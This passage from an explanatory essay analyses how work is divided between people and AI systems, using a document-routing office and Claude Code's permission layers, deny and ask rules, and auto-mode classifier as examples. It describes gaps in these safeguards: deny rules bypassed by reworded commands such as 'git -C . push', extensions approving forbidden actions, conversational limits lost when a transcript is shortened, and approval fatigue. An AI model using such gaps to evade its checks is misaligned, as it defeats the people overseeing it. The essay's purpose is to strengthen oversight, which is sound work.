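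When the program asks for approval less often, it also gets fewer corrections. If a developer approves five changes to a file without reading them, the program may make a harmful sixth change without asking her. The record of approvals then shows no refusal, because she had no chance to refuse. A router that has stopped sending handwriting to the clerks similarly lacks evidence about their skill, but this program may never receive evidence that its own actions were harmful.

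Hedwig has some safeguards. Fixed limits, such as a ban on writing to a certain folder, apply before the learned score. A developer can inspect what Hedwig has inferred and withdraw trust from one topic or file without erasing the rest. Hedwig can also run the project's tests on approved changes, which may catch faults the developer missed. It also records how carefully she reviews changes, so it could in principle give hasty approvals less weight.

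Shukla and colleagues did not test whether these safeguards stop the loop. They invented a cautious and a permissive developer, gave Hedwig 20 decisions from each, and ran two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. Hedwig asked the cautious developer six times and the permissive one four times. Another AI model judged which questions were necessary, based on each developer's stated preferences. By that standard, no question to the permissive developer was necessary, whether or not the changes were sound. The researchers ran each condition once, with no real users, and call the evaluation illustrative.

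They also acknowledge that a fixed 90% mark adapts poorly when a developer's preferences change, and suggest giving recent decisions more weight. That would help if the developer has become stricter, but it would make matters worse if she has become careless after hundreds of prompts, because her least careful answers would count the most. To tell which has happened, the program would need evidence other than her approvals, such as a colleague's review of a random sample of the actions it let through.

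## Which design leaves people able to change the division of labor?

A developer whose agent has stopped asking about a file may want the question back. To get it, she has to notice that it has gone, then find the setting that removed it and change it. Revising a division of labor, rather than overruling one assignment, depends on five conditions. In the document office they are:

- The manager can see the current policy, including exceptions such as the one for damaged scans.
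- She can predict what a change would do, such as which documents the clerks would lose if she lowered the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.70.
- She has the authority to make the change, and nobody can reverse it without her knowledge.
- She has enough clerks, with enough skill, to take work back from the AI.
- She can confirm that the change took effect by checking where the next documents went.

An office can meet four of these and still be unable to change the division of labor. At 45 seconds each, the 240 handwritten documents take the clerks three hours, and all 1,000 would take twelve and a half. If the office has cut its staff to fit the three hours, the manager can switch off the AI but has nobody to read the other 760 documents. The American postal service has only one of its 55 encoding centers left, so it could hardly go back to having people read half of all addresses.

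| Condition | Threshold policy | Proposal and approval | Automatic routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the policy | Yes, while the rules are few | Only one proposal at a time | Only by studying where cases went |
| Predict a change | Yes, by applying the new rule to old cases | Hard, because it depends on clerks' future answers | Only by running the new version on old cases |
| Authority | The manager, over all cases | The clerk, over one case | Whoever controls the router's settings and training |
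| Staff and skill | Depends on which cases people get | Good, if clerks really read each case | Depends on which cases people get |
| Confirm the change | Compare the log with the rule | Watch each answer take effect | Compare the log before and after |

Staffing and skills depend on which cases people get, whether a manager or an AI router assigns them. Clerks who read only handwriting for two years will be out of practice with damaged scans under either design. If clerks have to approve the AI's work, they see every case, but glancing at the AI's reading of a letter is poor practice for reading it themselves.

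### Rules that people write

A clerk or a customer can read the rule "damaged scans stay with the AI" and object to it without knowing any statistics. The clerk who remembers the paper files can point out the 40 scans for which the rule is wrong. The manager can add an exception, test it, and delete it if it doesn't help. As long as the AI hasn't changed, going back to yesterday's cutoff restores yesterday's policy exactly, but it doesn't correct the letters misread in the meantime.

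These advantages shrink as the number of rules grows. Suppose the office also has a rule that handwritten letters go to a clerk. A damaged handwritten letter matches both rules, and where it goes depends on which one the software applies first. Ten yes-or-no features of a document make 1,024 combinations, and nobody will have thought about most of them.

Rules also stay in force after the people who wrote them leave. The exception for damaged scans makes sense while clerks read only half of them correctly. If its author leaves and the office later hires clerks who read 80% correctly, the office gets 32 fewer right answers in every 1,000 documents by keeping the exception. The new manager may leave it alone because she doesn't know why it is there. If the author, the date and the measured accuracies were recorded beside each rule, she could see what to recheck.

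Claude Code avoids this uncertainty by first checking the rules that forbid an action (deny rules). According to Anthropic, a narrower rule that allows the action does not override them. If a company forbids every command of Amazon's cloud tool and a developer then allows only the one that lists stored files, that command stays blocked. This order is easy to learn and errs toward caution, but someone who expects the more specific rule to take precedence will predict the wrong result.

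### Changing one number in a router

A learned router holds estimates of the AI's accuracy p(x) and the clerks' accuracy q(x) for every group of cases it can tell apart, so a manager can revise all its assignments at once. If an error becomes L times as costly while a clerk's time costs the same, a case should go to a clerk when

q(x) − p(x) > c / L.

Suppose half of the 240 handwritten documents are in joined script, where clerks are 18 points more accurate than the AI, and half are in neat capitals, where clerks are 7 points more accurate. With c at 0.10, only the joined script goes to clerks. If a new fine doubles the cost of an error, c drops to 0.05 and the capitals go to clerks as well. A manager who had written a cutoff for each type of document would have had to recalculate every cutoff.

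But the effect on particular letters is hard to foresee, especially when clerks' time is limited. Say the clerks have time to read only 120 documents, all currently in joined script, and 60 of the letters in capitals come from courts. The manager triples the weight given to errors on court letters. The clerks' advantage on those 60 letters now counts as 3 × 0.07 = 0.21, more than the 0.18 for joined script, so the clerks read them instead of 60 letters in joined script. The office makes about four fewer errors on court letters and about eleven more on the others. This follows from the value she put on court letters, but she may not have expected the additional errors in private people's mail.

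She could find out beforehand by running the new setting on last month's documents and listing those that would have gone elsewhere. The same replay works for written rules. It shows where documents would go but not whether they would be read better there, since there are no clerks' answers for letters the AI handled. If the router keeps learning, its assignments next month may also differ from the replay.

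### A veto over single cases

A clerk can stop one assignment by refusing it, but that doesn't change the policy. The same is true when a German tax official pulls out a single return or an operator overrides the simulated robotic arm. To change the policy, the clerk has to find someone who can change the program.

Claude Code lets users turn an answer into a rule, but it is easier to create a rule that allows an action than one that forbids it. In Anthropic's example, a prompt about a test command offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. Two of these widen what the agent may do from then on, and none narrows it. A user who wants to forbid the command permanently has to open the list of rules or edit a settings file.

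She can also tell the agent in conversation not to do something, and in auto mode the classifier will block matching actions. But Anthropic warns that the program doesn't store such limits as rules. The classifier rereads them from the transcript each time, so a limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

A better design might keep track of the proposals a clerk turns down. After the clerk has turned down the same kind of proposal five times, the program could show the manager those cases and suggest a rule for her to approve or reject.

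### Layers of authority in Claude Code

Claude Code reads settings from several places, and according to Anthropic, the employer's managed settings override all the others. Options typed at the start of a session rank second, followed by the developer's own settings for the project, the team's shared settings, and the developer's general settings. If a setting can hold only one value, Claude Code uses the one from the highest-ranked place. It merges lists of permission rules, so each file can add rules but can't remove another file's.

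| Part of the policy | Who sets it | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in managed settings | Employer | Add to them, but not remove them |
| Her own deny, ask and allow rules | Developer | Change them at any time |
| Starting mode | Anthropic, unless the employer or developer chooses | Switch, unless the employer has removed a mode |
| Classifier's built-in rules | Anthropic | Add to them or replace most of them |
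| Number of blocks before the program asks again | Anthropic | Nothing |

Anthropic explains that employers can use managed settings to choose a starting mode while still letting people switch to auto mode, or use a separate setting to remove auto mode so that nobody can select it. Anthropic says one customer, Garner Health, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

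Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks, and ask rules, which make the program stop for an answer, still do so in auto mode. The classifier judges most of what remains by rules in ordinary English. As Anthropic sets them out, they work in four tiers:

1. Hard blocks, such as sending secrets outside the company, apply whatever the user asks.
2. Soft blocks apply to destructive actions unless something in the next two tiers clears them.
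3. Written exceptions clear matching soft blocks.
4. An explicit request from the user clears the remaining soft blocks. "Force-push this branch" counts as explicit, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

A developer can't delete a soft block that her company adds to managed settings, but this order lets her override it with an exception of her own. Anthropic therefore tells companies to use a deny rule in managed settings for anything that must never happen.

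Deny rules have gaps too, because they match the text of a command. A rule against "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, doesn't stop "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which limits what any program can access, when a restriction must not be bypassed. On a computer without managed settings or a company login, an extension the user has installed can also approve an action that their own deny rule forbids.

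Claude Code makes it fairly easy to see a policy and confirm a change. One screen lists every permission rule with the file it came from, and edits there apply from the agent's next action. A separate command prints the rules the classifier is using. Predicting the effect of a change is harder because a model interprets those rules. The program can have an AI review a user's custom rules and flag ambiguous ones, but the review doesn't show how those rules would have applied to last week's actions.

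### User, employer or vendor

The employer's written rules take precedence over the user's, but the vendor decides what the program does with the rules. When Anthropic changed the default mode in August 2026, it also asked some people who had chosen another mode whether they wanted to switch. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

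The default also depends on the software version. According to Anthropic, it reached the remaining plans only with version 2.1.283, so two colleagues on an Enterprise plan who have never chosen a mode can start in different modes if only one of them has updated the program.

A vendor can also change what an existing rule does. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped extensions' own actions from triggering prompts, even where the user had written an ask rule. Deny rules and company policy still apply to those actions. An ask rule that a developer wrote in October is unchanged in her file, but it now covers fewer actions.

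Users can also choose whether to receive Anthropic's changes to the classifier's rules. If a custom list includes a marker for the defaults, the user keeps getting updates to the built-in rules. Without the marker, the custom list replaces the built-in one, which Anthropic advises only for people who intend to take full ownership of the list. But on October 31, Anthropic changed the program so that a custom list of exceptions no longer removed one built-in rule, about scheduled tasks.

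The model that interprets the rules also changes. By September the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic can substitute another model from its own servers.

A vendor has good reasons to keep this power. It learns of attacks on many customers and can close a gap for all of them at once, while most users never reread their settings. Many users also loosen the checks when they can. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all of them. The first time a user starts a session in this mode, the program prompts her to accept responsibility for what happens, then saves her answer and never prompts her again.

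But a company that reviews only its own settings file would miss most of these changes, because the file stays the same. It could keep a list of, say, 50 test actions that the program should allow, ask about or block, and run them in a scratch project after every update. These tests would catch a change in the program's behavior whether it came from a new default, a new classifier or a colleague's exception.

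### What people want to hand over

Who owns the policy would matter less if everyone wanted the same one. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to support in emotional distress. Each person saw one random task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. This produced 2,601 ratings between April and July 2026.

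| Area | Want the AI to do none | Want the AI to do all | Average, from 0 (none) to 4 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% | 2.06 |

In personal finance, almost as many people wanted to hand everything over to AI as wanted to hand over nothing. Any single default would be badly wrong for at least one of these groups, even if it suited the average person.

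People who trusted the AI one point more, on a five-point scale, wanted about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation for tasks they had already used AI for, and less where they feared life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors. These are correlations, so experience with AI may have made people more willing to delegate, or people who were already willing may have tried AI first. If experience changes what people want, the division of work they choose in the first month may not suit them in the second year.

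Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the AI to carry out much of a task while they keep involvement, oversight or the final say. The evidence is stronger for involvement than for oversight or the final say. In 48.0% of the 2,156 usable written answers, people asked the AI to do the task itself. They asked for help or collaboration in 66.2%, and for both in 25.6%. They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule in only 8.8%. The question was how the AI should perform the task, and many people may therefore have taken their own authority for granted. People who wanted no automation never saw the question.

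The participants were probably friendlier to AI than most Americans, since 61.9% had a positive view of it and 88.2% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. They also rated imagined tasks and never experienced the results. Still, the variation in their answers is a reason to let people reserve cases for themselves, including some that an AI would handle more accurately.

### Proposals in *Intelligent AI Delegation*

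*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework that defines delegation as a series of allocation decisions that also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. The delegator and the delegate can each be a person or an AI.

They would give agents less freedom when a mistake can't be undone. An agent could draft an email or flag a database entry fairly freely, but sending the email or deleting the database would need tighter control. They also borrow the idea of a *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and ask how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The clerk whose approval queue kept growing had passed that limit.

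Another borrowed idea is the *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions that a worker carries out without question. When agents pass a task along a chain, each may carry out a slightly misunderstood request because nothing in it is plainly forbidden. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous and either challenge it or ask a person.

The framework calls for a steeper *authority gradient*, a larger gap in authority between the two sides, when a task can't be undone. But the researchers also explain that in cockpits and hospitals a steep gradient can keep junior staff from speaking up about a mistake. So an office that limits what an agent may do would also need to give it an easy way to raise doubts.

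They also argue that oversight should adjust to the task and its circumstances. That could save a lot of human attention, but if the system chooses its own level of oversight, people will find the policy harder to see and predict. The manager could save attention and keep the policy clear and predictable by defining a few levels herself and writing down what moves a document from one to another.

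### A combined design

An office can use written rules for the decisions people care most about and a router for the rest. In the document office, this would take four steps:

1. The manager sets limits and reserves cases. For example, the AI must keep the old address whenever it records a new one, so that a clerk can undo the change, and clerks read all letters from courts.
2. The router assigns everything else, using a cost of error and a limit on clerks' time that the manager has set.
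3. Software sends clerks a random 5% of the documents that the router would have left with the AI.
4. The routing policy lapses after three months unless a named person renews it.

Suppose 50 of the clean documents are court letters. Clerks read clean documents slightly less accurately than the AI, so reserving these letters for clerks would mean three to four fewer right answers. The random 5% loses about three more if the clerks' answers count. The office would get about 882 documents right with about 325 human checks, while the router alone gets 888 right with 240 checks. The office would still do better than with the plain cutoff of 0.80, which gets 872 right with 400 checks.

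When the policy lapses, work should fall back to the plain cutoff. The clerks would then have about five hours of reading per batch instead of about four, enough of a nuisance to remind the manager that the policy has lapsed, but not enough to stop work. If everything went to the clerks, they would have more than twelve hours of reading per batch, and the manager would have to renew the policy whatever she thought of it. If everything went to the AI, a missed renewal deadline would give it the whole job. The limits and reserved cases from the first step should stay in force after a lapse.

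| Part of the design | Already in use or tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and reserved cases | Claude Code's deny and ask rules | Whether staff keep the list short and current |
| Routing inside the limits | Learned routers, mostly with recorded or simulated people | Routing in a real office whose staff change |
| Random share for people | Required by German tax law, though officials often checked carelessly | Whether a small share keeps people in practice |
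| Lapse unless renewed | Some single-session permissions in Claude Code | A lapsing policy for a whole office |

Claude Code, in the last row, is a small example. According to Anthropic, a user's permission for the agent to edit files without asking ends with the session, while a similar permission for a shell command can last indefinitely. This shows that permissions that expire are easy to build, but not whether they lead to better policies.

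A renewal is useful only if the manager has evidence to judge by, and a 5% sample may be too small. It includes eight damaged scans per batch, so at one batch a week she would have 104 after three months, too few to confirm a ten-point gap between the clerks and the AI. Sampling 20% of the damaged scans would halve the standard error but add two or three errors per batch.

A manager could also come to renew the policy out of habit, as developers can when approving commands. She decides only four times a year, so she has more time to think than a developer who answers dozens of prompts a day, but after several uneventful renewals she may stop reading the draft. The office could test this by adding one plainly wrong rule to the draft and seeing whether she removes it.
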